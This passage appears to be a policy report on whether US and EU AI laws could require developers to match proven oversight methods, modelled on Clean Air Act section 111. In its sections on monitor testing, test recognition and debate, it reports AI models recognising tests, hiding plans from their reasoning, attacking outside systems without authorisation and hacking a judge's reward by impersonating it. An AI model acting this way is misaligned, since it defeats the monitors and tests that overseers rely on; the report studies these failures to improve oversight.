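No American AI law in force requires developers to match the performance of a proven safety method. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, but each developer decides what to commit to in its plan. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, licensed outsiders would judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are adequate, which could sometimes push a developer towards a proven method. The European Union comes somewhat closer, because it requires developers to test their most powerful models with methods that reflect the "state of the art".

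### Published promises in three states

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies mainly to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident involving a model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The framework must cover how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities and applies safeguards, as well as the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight.

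SB 53 sets no performance level for any of this. Its main sanction is a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which the state can seek if a company breaks its own framework. Suppose two developers each use a second AI model to monitor their coding systems. One promises that its monitor will flag at least 95 per cent of harmful actions in tests, while the other promises only to "monitor for harmful actions". If both monitors flag 80 per cent, the first developer has broken its framework and the second probably has not. This gives companies a reason to promise little. A company may also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

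The law does require a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" incorporating national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". But a developer can describe its approach without adopting the best method. A method that no developer uses also cannot be an industry consensus, however good the evidence for it, whereas Section 111 does not require industry consensus.

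New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is slightly more demanding. Under the amendment put before the New York State Senate (2026), a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same subjects, and must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may make rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements. The office could perhaps make developers publish the miss rates of their oversight methods, which would be useful evidence for a later standard, but this power would not let it require developers to lower those rates.

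Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require such audits. The auditor has access to unredacted documents, assesses the company's internal controls, and reports whether the company has substantially complied with the act's requirements on frameworks and disclosure. Audits make a company's promises more credible but do not strengthen them. An auditor could confirm that the second developer in the example does monitor for harmful actions, but would have little legal basis for objecting that the monitor misses a fifth of them.

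The states' arrangements for updating these duties are also weak. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the evidence every year, but only to recommend changes to which models and companies the law covers. Agencies in New York and Illinois will write annual reports that may recommend wider amendments. If either agency concluded that every developer should match a proven oversight method, it would have to persuade the legislature to pass a new law.

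### The state of the art and the law of negligence

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", and to mitigate systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, beyond what companies already accept as best practice. Under that definition, a method proven in a university laboratory could count before any developer had adopted it. The Code also encourages developers to find other methods that are at least as safe, much as section 111 lets a plant's operator choose how to meet its limit.

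However, European officials do not have to find that a particular method works, derive a level of performance from it and show that other developers can reach that level. A developer may therefore learn what the state of the art was only when a regulator accuses it of falling behind, whereas an American company can read an EPA limit before it builds a plant.

American negligence law can also require a company to take a precaution that most of its industry has ignored. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Their crews had no working radios and missed the weather reports that led other tugs to take shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. Someone injured by an AI system could similarly argue that its developer should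 have used a proven oversight method.

A negligence claim against a developer for not using a safety method would be available only after an injury, and the victim would have to show that the method would probably have prevented it. Courts could also disagree about the same method. Developers can be held liable in negligence for ignoring good evidence, but negligence law does not set a common level of safety that the industry must meet by a certain date.

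### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI in June 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. Developers of the most capable models may then give the government access to them for up to 30 days before release. The order called this framework voluntary, and Tech Policy Press quotes a clause under which it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing".

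The government soon acted more forcefully. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) called this a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary programme was a licensing system in practice.

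The programme differs from section 111 in what officials measure. A test of hacking ability shows how dangerous a model might be, much as EPA's first finding under section 111 shows that an industry pollutes enough to need regulating. The test does not show whether any safeguard works, or how well other developers could use that safeguard.

The government has also not made its standards public. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). An outside engineer found the apparent error in EPA's cement tests because he could see the measurements. Nobody outside government can check the AI tests in the same way, though there may be good reasons to keep some hacking tests secret. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint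 State* (2026) describes the order as part of a wider pattern of governing through broad executive discretion.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. On 23 July, they introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which the House referred to two committees (LegiScan, 2026).

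The FRONTIER Act would make large developers publish frameworks and hire auditors, as Illinois does. "Very large" developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess whether their safeguards are adequate. Safeguards are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer is "very large" if it has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

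A developer could pass this test without matching a proven method. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $40 billion and a 2 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $20 billion. A well-tested oversight method would cost $100 million and halve that chance. The verifier could approve the model without the method because the expected benefits already exceed the expected loss, even though spending the $100 million would avoid $10 billion in expected losses. A regulator with a power like section 111 could require the improvement.

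If the expected benefits were only $15 billion, the model would fail the test without the method and pass with it. The verifier would then have to recommend the method or something equally effective. The test can also be stricter than section 111, because a model whose risks outweigh its benefits would fail even if its developer used the best safeguards available.

A developer that received a recommendation would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do. The bill does not clearly require the developer to follow the recommendation. It would require the Commerce Department to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but that phrase appears among the provisions on licensing verifiers and may apply only to verifiers.

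The government would have more power in an emergency. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development or use, and could make the suspension depend on whether particular safeguards were in place. The Secretary could in effect require a developer to install a proven oversight method before releasing the model again. But a first order would lapse after at most 45 days and a final order after 90 unless renewed. Each order would also bind only that developer and those connected with it, so other companies with similar models could continue without the method.

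### Why Congress would have to grant the power clearly

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. An executive order can tell agencies how to use those powers but cannot give them new ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already develops tests for advanced models, but it has no legal authority to regulate, as Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation points out. Export controls let the Commerce Department restrict who receives a technology, but they are a poor basis for telling every developer what share of harmful actions its oversight methods must catch.

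The best argument that the FRONTIER Act grants such a power would rest on section 3(b), under which a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set "minimum requirements" for frameworks and review them every year. The Under Secretary might try to use this provision to require that every framework include an oversight method with a miss rate of no more than 5 per cent. Developers would reply that the bill mostly requires a framework to contain information about how the company manages risk, and that requiring a company to describe its safeguards does not require it to reach a given result.

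The developers would probably win. After *Loper Bright*, judges would not have to defer to the official's reading, and *West Virginia v. EPA* suggests they would be wary of finding a broad power in vague words. EPA lost the asbestos case because it prescribed procedures where Congress had authorised emission limits. An AI regulator would make the reverse mistake if it set a performance level where Congress had authorised rules about documents.

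Congress could avoid this dispute by stating that the regulator may set performance levels and specifying what evidence it needs and how it should weigh cost. Exempting the regulator from ordinary rulemaking procedures could make a mistaken standard binding sooner, because it would remove public comment, which exposed weaknesses in EPA's cement and lime data. Congress might still consider an exemption because developers can replace a model within months.

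### Who would make the finding?

Several bodies could see part of the evidence for a standard. The table includes the draft Great American AI Act, as described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

| Body | What it would judge | What it could see |
|---|---|---|
| Outside auditors in Illinois | Whether a developer followed the act | Unredacted documents and other necessary material |
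| New York's new office | Incident reports and summaries of risk assessments | What developers send, plus any further reporting it requires |
| Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act | Whether one very large developer's safeguards are adequate | Unredacted records, staff and systems |
| Under Secretary of Commerce under the FRONTIER Act | Minimum contents of frameworks, and who may be a verifier | Verifiers' unredacted reports and supporting material, on request |
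| CAISI under the Great American draft | Voluntary standards, and who may be a verifier | Verifiers' audit reports and its own evaluations |

None of these bodies would have the job of comparing oversight methods across developers and declaring that one was good enough to set a standard. The Under Secretary would be in the best position to do this. Verifiers would report on every very large developer at least twice a year, so the office could learn which methods had failed and under what conditions. It would also need researchers who could check the results. The Great American draft included $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, authority to pay experts above normal government rates, and a programme for testing AI systems with the national laboratories. The FRONTIER Act contains none of these.

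Verifiers would be less suited to setting a common standard. A verifier might require every client to match a particular oversight method, but a developer that disliked this could look for a more lenient verifier. King argues that competition would reward good work, because an incompetent verifier's reputation would suffer and the government could revoke its licence. Those risks would deter obvious negligence, but they would do less to stop verifiers from setting somewhat different standards, as state officials do when they decide air permits one at a time.

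Evaluators working inside AI companies could supply some of the missing evidence. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Such evaluators could examine how an oversight method performs on a company's real work, including failures the company would not otherwise publish. METR works at both companies, so it might be able to apply the same test at each, which would help show whether one company's results hold at the other.

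These arrangements depend on the companies' consent. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, while OpenAI sets the scope of the work by agreement and can redact confidential information or request delays. A company might reasonably want to hide the kinds of action its monitor misses, because an attacker could exploit them, but a regulator would need those details to justify a standard. Such details could not go into a public docket like EPA's, so an AI law would need to let critics and judges examine them under confidentiality rules. Otherwise, the best evidence about an oversight method might be unusable.

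### Should the law prescribe methods yet?

King considers it a strength that the FRONTIER Act does not fix today's technical standards in law, because they would soon be out of date. That risk is a good objection to a statute that names a particular oversight method or sets a permanent miss rate, but a weaker one to a law like section 111, in which Congress wrote the test and left EPA to choose the control and revise the limit. EPA's reviews are too slow for AI, however, and the FRONTIER Act's yearly review of framework rules would suit AI better.

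*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) recommended that governments start with broad principles, closely supervise how developers apply them, and probably move towards specific rules over time. It argued that many safety practices were new, the risks were poorly understood, and developers were best placed to improve the practices. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they can become outdated or encourage superficial compliance.

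That recommendation leaves open how a government would know when to adopt a specific rule. Under a requirement of adequate demonstration, the government could decide this one method at a time. A regulator might set a performance level for monitoring coding systems once it had good evidence, while still applying broad principles to tasks that lack a reliable method.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should focus on large AI developers as companies instead of on individual models. The size of a training run may soon be a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, and some risks come from what a company does with its models before release. Their approach is a sensible way to decide who must comply, and the FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds resemble it, but it does not remove the need to look at particular systems.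 An oversight method that works on a company's coding system may fail on its medical adviser, so a single performance level for the whole company could be too lenient for the coding system and unachievable for the medical adviser.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed standards that regulators could tighten but never loosen. This would stop a new administration from weakening a rule, as EPA did with its mercury limit for lignite plants. But regulators could not correct a standard that proved too strict, which could lead a cautious regulator to make the first one too lax. AI adds a difficulty that EPA did not have with scrubbers, because a more capable model may be harder to oversee. Developers may be unable to achieve this year's miss rate with next year's systems, and a standard that could not be loosened would then keep those systems off the market. Some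 people would welcome that result, but Congress should choose it openly.

Supporters of "catalytic regulation" would rely more on positive incentives. The government could, for example, pay for tests or favor systems with well-tested safeguards when buying AI. These incentives could produce evidence, as federal grants did for carbon capture, without requiring the government to prove in advance that a method is ready. But a developer can decline them and leave other people exposed to the risk.

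Nobody appears to have published a developed comparison with section 111, or the related argument that oversight research could make regulation possible even if no developer uses the results. The closest statement in these laws may be a finding in SB 53 that better evidence can help policymakers "recognize leading safety practices". The argument about oversight research goes further. Under it, a university or public laboratory that showed a method works could give a regulator grounds to make every frontier developer match it. Anyone making this argument would have to explain how the regulator would get access to developers' own systems, since results on a public model may not carry over to them and developers may withhold their own results.

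## What would an AI oversight method have to show?

To pass a test like section 111's, an AI oversight method would need a record from which a regulator could derive a performance level, and reasons to think other developers could reach that level in time. The test below is this report's own adaptation of section 111 and the D.C. Circuit's decisions. It is not existing law, and a legislature might reasonably change parts of it.

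In the example of the bank's coding system, a second AI model, the monitor, checks every action the system takes and passes suspicious ones to an engineer. A regulator is considering a rule that would allow oversight of such systems to miss at most 10 per cent of harmful actions.

### A defined method and a measured outcome

EPA has to identify a control system before it can set a limit. "AI monitoring" would be too vague to identify one, so a usable definition would specify the model that does the monitoring, its instructions, what it can see, how suspicious an action must look before the monitor flags it, and whether the action waits for the engineer's decision. Another laboratory should be able to rebuild the method from this description and get similar results.

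The definition must also specify which actions the monitor checks, because even a very accurate monitor can't catch an action it isn't given. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of its models' work, for cases where a model had broken into outside systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found three incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts that belonged in the search, where it found a fourth incident in August.

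The regulator would need both the miss rate and the false alarm rate. Overall accuracy is almost useless when harmful actions are rare. If 10 actions in a million are harmful, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99.999 per cent of the time. The miss rate is not enough by itself, because a monitor that flags everything has a miss rate of zero. A developer that reported only how many suspicious actions its monitor had flagged would fail this part of the test.

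Somebody also has to decide which actions were harmful. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that a measured harm rate depends on how testers try to provoke harm and how they score the results, so it can change even if the model does not. The regulator should therefore fix the scoring rule before the test. In the acid case, the D.C. Circuit similarly sent back one part of the acid mist standard as too subjective but upheld the numerical limit on the amount of mist, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's (1973) summary.

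Human reviewers make mistakes too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a blog post on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, peralice (2026) describes skimming answers that an automatic grader had marked as cheating and at first suspecting bugs in the grader. After looking more closely, peralice found that the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code. A less careful tester would have recorded those correct flags as false alarms.

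### The class of systems and the choice of tests

A class should contain AI systems on which the method works in roughly the same way. "Coding systems that can change a company's live software" might be a suitable class, while "AI systems" would be too broad. The regulator might have to divide the coding systems further, for example by whether the monitor can read the system's written reasoning.

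Within the class, the regulator would have to identify the factors that could change the miss rate. For the bank's monitor, these probably include the length of a code change, the programming language, how well the system hides what it is doing, and how capable the system is compared with the monitor. Tests should cover the range of each factor, or the regulator should explain why that factor doesn't matter. In *National Lime*, the D.C. Circuit wanted this kind of explanation in EPA's first supporting document so that the public could comment on it.

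The equivalent of the lime data would be results from a monitor tested only on short changes with obvious faults, when the systems it is supposed to check mostly write long ones. A less obvious variable can also distort a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models distinguish tests from real use. The choice of model that produced the real-use transcripts accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in the scores and could change which models ranked highest.

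Developers can make tests more representative by building them from real work. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI piloted a check using de-identified conversations that broadly represented recent use of an earlier model. Such conversations show what users ask for but may contain few attempts at serious harm. Testers would still have to add those, and they can't think of everything. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that two Anthropic models never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its tests, but warned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

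### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a method fails with probability p each time, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record can't rule out every failure rate above zero, but it makes high ones implausible. The usual cut-off is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

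If a method has no failures in n trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1 per cent. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such trials, or 2,995 by the exact formula. Kaur applies the same reasoning to public collections of test prompts, one of which has 520, and concludes that they are large enough to test for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

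A method can still pass with a few failures, but they raise the number of trials it needs. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems that learn by trial and error, gives the numbers required for a 5 per cent failure rate at 90 per cent confidence. The last column shows the results of similar calculations for the stricter target.

| Failures seen | Trials to show a rate below 5% (90% confidence) | Trials to show a rate below 0.1% (95% confidence) |
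|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 77 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 105 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | 132 | about 7,800 |

Testers have to choose the number of trials in advance. If they see a failure and keep adding trials until the record looks good enough, the stated confidence is too high.

Only harmful actions count as trials when measuring a miss rate. If 10 actions in a million are harmful, the bank's system would have to take 300 million actions to produce 3,000 harmful ones, and somebody would have to find them all to know what the monitor had missed. In practice, testers would plant harmful actions, and the proposed 10 per cent limit would require far fewer than 3,000. If the monitor missed 20 of 300 planted actions, the testers could say with 95 per cent confidence that its miss rate on actions of that kind was below 10 per cent.

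The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests made up of 100 scenarios, each worded 30 ways. If the wording never affects the result, the developer has only 100 independent trials, and passing them all shows only that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent.

Harder tests can partly make up for small numbers. In an illustration by Kaur, a skilled attempt to provoke harm succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. One failed attempt then gives as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts would give in deciding whether a model's harm rate was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. The equivalent test for a monitor would be an expert, or another AI model, trying hard to slip harmful code past it.

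### Reliable operation

A monitor may work well in a test and then crash, fall behind on a busy day or lose access to the records it needs. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of harmful actions while it is running but is off for 6 per cent of the system's actions. It then misses about 11 per cent overall, which is over the 10 per cent limit. Outages caused the same difficulty for carbon capture plants. The bank could make its coding system stop whenever the monitor stops, which is easier than stopping a power station but could still halt urgent repairs. Leaving outages out of the test, as EPA's contractor did when equipment broke down at the Oregon cement kiln, would overstate the monitor's performance.

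An AI system may also try again after the monitor blocks it. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous four-step task in which an AI system has failed ten test attempts at each step. They calculate how many attempts the system could make while this record still supports, with 97.5 per cent confidence, the claim that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1 per cent. The limit is 169 attempts if every failure sends the system back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress.

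An oversight method that blocks one bad action but lets the system continue from the same point may therefore protect much less than single-attempt tests suggest. The tests also can't confirm the calculation's assumption that the system never has a better chance at any step in real use than it had in testing.

### A level others can reach, and the time to reach it

A good result at one developer would show that the method works there, but to set a limit for all developers, the regulator would need good results from others or a sound reason to expect them. Suppose the monitor misses 3 per cent of planted actions at the developer that invented it, and 6 and 8 per cent at two others. All three results would support a limit of 10 per cent. For a limit of 3 per cent, the regulator would have to explain what the other two could change to meet it. For example, they might be able to let their monitors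 read the coding system's reasoning, if only the inventor's monitor does so now.

To discard the 8 per cent result because that developer had "set the monitor up badly", the regulator would need evidence of the bad set-up other than the result itself. EPA had no such evidence when it dropped Plant A from the lime data. Developers would also need access to the method or an equivalent. If the inventor kept essential parts secret, competitors might be unable to reach the level, however good the published results were.

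Lead time would usually be shorter than for a scrubber, since installing software requires no construction. A monitor that reads a system's ordinary outputs might need a few months of testing and staff training, while a method that requires retraining the model could take much longer. If the method still needed work, the regulator could list the remaining steps and explain why developers could complete each one in time, as in the diesel case. A general expectation that oversight research will progress would not be enough.

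As under section 111, a longer lead time would give the regulator more room to predict improvements. It would also give developers time to replace the systems the regulator tested. A two-year deadline might let engineers finish the monitor, but the regulator could end up applying the limit to models that nobody had studied when it set the limit.

### What does each catch cost?

Suppose the bank's coding system takes one million actions, 10 of them harmful. The monitor has a 10 per cent miss rate and a 1 per cent false alarm rate, and the engineer's review costs $2 per flag. The monitor catches nine harmful actions and wrongly flags about 10,000 acceptable ones. Reviewing all the flags costs about $20,000, or roughly $2,200 per harmful action caught. The table compares this monitor with a more precise one and with one that flags actions on weaker suspicion.

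| | Original monitor | More precise monitor | More suspicious monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| False alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Harmful actions caught | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Acceptable actions flagged | about 10,000 | about 1,000 | about 50,000 |
| Cost of reviews | about $20,000 | about $2,000 | about $100,000 |
| Cost per catch | about $2,200 | about $220 | about $10,000 |

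The more suspicious monitor catches one more harmful action for an extra $80,000. Whether that is exorbitant depends on the harm. The extra spending would be a poor bargain if the action would have led to a $500 repair, but a good one if it would have emptied customers' accounts. Cost per catch also rises as harmful actions become rarer. With one harmful action per million instead of 10, the original monitor would cost about $22,000 per catch. A regulator that looked only at cost per catch might drop the monitor just as the remaining harmful actions became more serious.

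The example leaves out the cost of running the monitor and assumes that the engineer recognises every harmful action. Real searches can also be much larger. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them, which the company's model Claude then reviewed. Human review would have cost $18.4 million at $2 per transcript. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is encouraging, but a method that finds four out of four could still miss just over 50 per cent of such incidents.

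Oversight can have side effects, just as scrubbers produce sludge. A monitor may read customers' private data, delay urgent work or lead the developer to make the coding system refuse legitimate requests. Some methods could make later oversight harder. If a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a bad plan, the model may learn to leave the plan out of its reasoning and follow it anyway. METR (2026) lists refraining from this kind of training among the useful steps OpenAI had taken. A regulator should test for this effect before calling a method the best, because a low miss rate could partly result from better concealment.

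### Harm without a common unit

EPA can measure sulphur dioxide in pounds, and a pound from one power plant is much the same as a pound from another. Misaligned actions, which are things an AI system does that its developers or users did not intend, have no such unit. A false statement about a test result and an attack on another company's network are both misaligned, but it would make no sense to count them as equal failures.

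Section 111, though, lets EPA limit emissions without measuring the harm they cause. The court let the agency regulate cement dust without putting a value on cleaner air. An AI regulator could similarly count defined actions, such as deleting data without permission or switching off a security control, and set a separate limit for each level of severity.

This works for actions that leave a clear trace, but it works badly for slow or subtle harms, such as financial advice that steers customers slightly towards worse products, where experts may disagree about whether any single answer was harmful. Legislators might have to fall back on work practice standards for those harms. Developers might also concentrate on the actions the law counts and neglect the rest, so a section 111 model could cover only part of the problem.

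### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a kiln whose dust is being measured, an AI model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested. Li and colleagues showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each did better than their predecessors. Li and colleagues argue that any safety case based on a recognisable test has to account for the possibility that the model might behave differently in real use.

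A model may recognise that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in tests and in real use when the models met warnings, restrictions or other obstacles. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test did not significantly change the results, but telling it what the test was measuring did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

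Peralice got a different result with Claude Fable 5.2. In one test that tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut, telling Fable 5.2 that the exercise measured its behaviour cut its cheating from 34 to 7 per cent. When the previous version was told the same thing, its cheating fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. Peralice calls the findings tentative, and they come from a single test. But together with Hsu and Arnesen's results, they suggest that a regulator can't correct for test recognition by subtracting a fixed amount, because the error may go in either direction and change with the next model.

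A model may also mistake a real situation for a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied this at AISI after a security incident during AISI's own evaluations. Their report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, was published in October 2026. They found that the model involved in the incident often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people its actions would affect were simulated. They found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning suggests it thought the situation was simulated.

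Good behaviour is harder to interpret than bad behaviour. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator once declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. METR has said it could become more concerned if future models show far fewer undesirable tendencies, because those models may have learned to evade detection.

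An oversight standard can measure the monitor's performance instead of the model's good behaviour. Testers can insert harmful actions into records of real work and count how many the monitor flags. The result doesn't depend on whether the coding system behaves well in a test. But the planted actions have to be as well hidden as real harmful ones, and a monitor that is an AI model may recognise them as planted and examine them more closely than usual.

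Pollution regulators also have some experience with test recognition. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emission tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only during those tests. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. Checks on AI systems in use could serve the same purpose. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists this kind of monitoring, along with simulated deployments and adversarial audits, in addition to fixed tests. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately, but a model may learn similar behavior in training without its developer knowing, so nobody can be sure which differences to look for.

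### Stronger successors

A new AI model may be better than its predecessor at evading a monitor and may try to do so more often, whereas limestone dust does not get better at passing through a filter. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than two earlier OpenAI models. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. These findings make it unsafe to assume that a particular oversight method will work on the next model, though neither shows that it will fail.

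The court in *Lignite* let EPA transfer results from one kind of boiler to another because the agency had good reasons. A regulator could look for similar reasons by testing an oversight method on several generations of models. Suppose a monitor misses 4 per cent of planted actions by one model, 6 per cent by its successor and 9 per cent by the one after that. The average is just over 6 per cent, but the trend suggests that the miss rate will pass the 10 per cent limit with the next model. If the miss rate stayed near 6 per cent while the models became much more capable, the case for transfer would be stronger. Developers can also upgrade the monitor, so it might keep pace with the models.

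A regulator should give reasons for predicting that a method will work. In the lime case, EPA said without explanation that precipitators could "easily" meet the limit on coal-burning kilns, where it had not tested them. An unexplained claim that a monitor will easily work on next year's model would have the same defect.

A cautious regulator could apply the limit only to models no more capable than those it had tested. That would leave the most capable models without a limit when they first appeared, which is probably when people most need one. Alternatively, the regulator could apply the limit to more capable models too, and require developers to show that each new model complies before release. That would protect people better, but the limit might then require something nobody has shown to be achievable.

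### Months and years

EPA has up to eight years to review a section 111 limit, while AI developers replace their models within months, and findings about those models can go out of date even faster. For example, Peralice wrote about models that kept cheating even when it was obvious they were being tested, and Fable 5.2 became an exception four days later.

A law on AI could set a shorter cycle and require new tests whenever a developer releases a major model. Some of those tests would be much faster than the months-long scrubber trial at Conesville. Testers can run many copies of an AI model at once, so 3,000 short trials might take days. If each cost $5, the total would be $15,000.

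Legal procedure is harder to speed up. A regulator could take public comments once on the miss-rate limit and the rules for testing, then apply both to each new model without repeating the comment process. That would work as long as developers could still meet the limit by improving their monitors. If no known method could meet the limit for a new model, the regulator would have to revise the limit, and developers might release several more models before the revision survived a challenge in court.

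## Does current evidence on AI oversight meet that test?

No oversight method yet has a record that would satisfy the whole test. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which block requests for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, come closest because the company has published their results on real traffic, their cost and their refusal rate. There is much less evidence for methods meant to oversee AI systems more capable than their overseers. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems and programming puzzles, and the results vary with the models used.

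### Debate before a weaker judge

In a debate, two copies of a strong AI model argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that judges who could not on their own find the flaw in a false argument would recognise it once the opposing copy pointed it out.

In early experiments, the benefit of debate depended on what the judge could see. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a story that the debaters could quote but the judge could not read. Human judges reached 88 per cent accuracy, against 60 per cent without a debate, and weaker AI judges reached 76 per cent, against 48. Later that year a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic problems, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, and found that it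 did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the gain in the first experiment therefore probably came from debaters finding the right passage. The second experiment is closer to the bank's situation, because the bank's engineer can already read the code.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in total on little-known scientific and technical subjects. In the basic version, each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate of up to 600 words between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In another group, a single model argued for one assigned answer, and accuracy did not improve.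 *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this one-sided arrangement resembles ordinary use of AI, where a person usually has to decide whether to accept one model's answer.

Debate helped people more than ordinary practice did, but they were still wrong 42 per cent of the time, when guessing would be wrong 50 per cent of the time. A weighted vote among several judges did better, with 65.3 per cent accuracy. Neither error rate is near the 10 per cent miss rate in the bank example. Carro and colleagues also asked some judges a related question after the debate, to see whether they had learned something general. Accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

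Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop just short of statistical significance. A regulator could not assume that debate will help one company's judge because it helps another's.

Debate looks more useful for training models. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a judge model scores another model's answers, and the second model learns to produce answers that score well. It may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task, a problem researchers call reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Without an opponent, the model began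 adding comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. Almost all its solutions contained such comments by 60 per cent of the way through training, and its accuracy declined while its scores rose.

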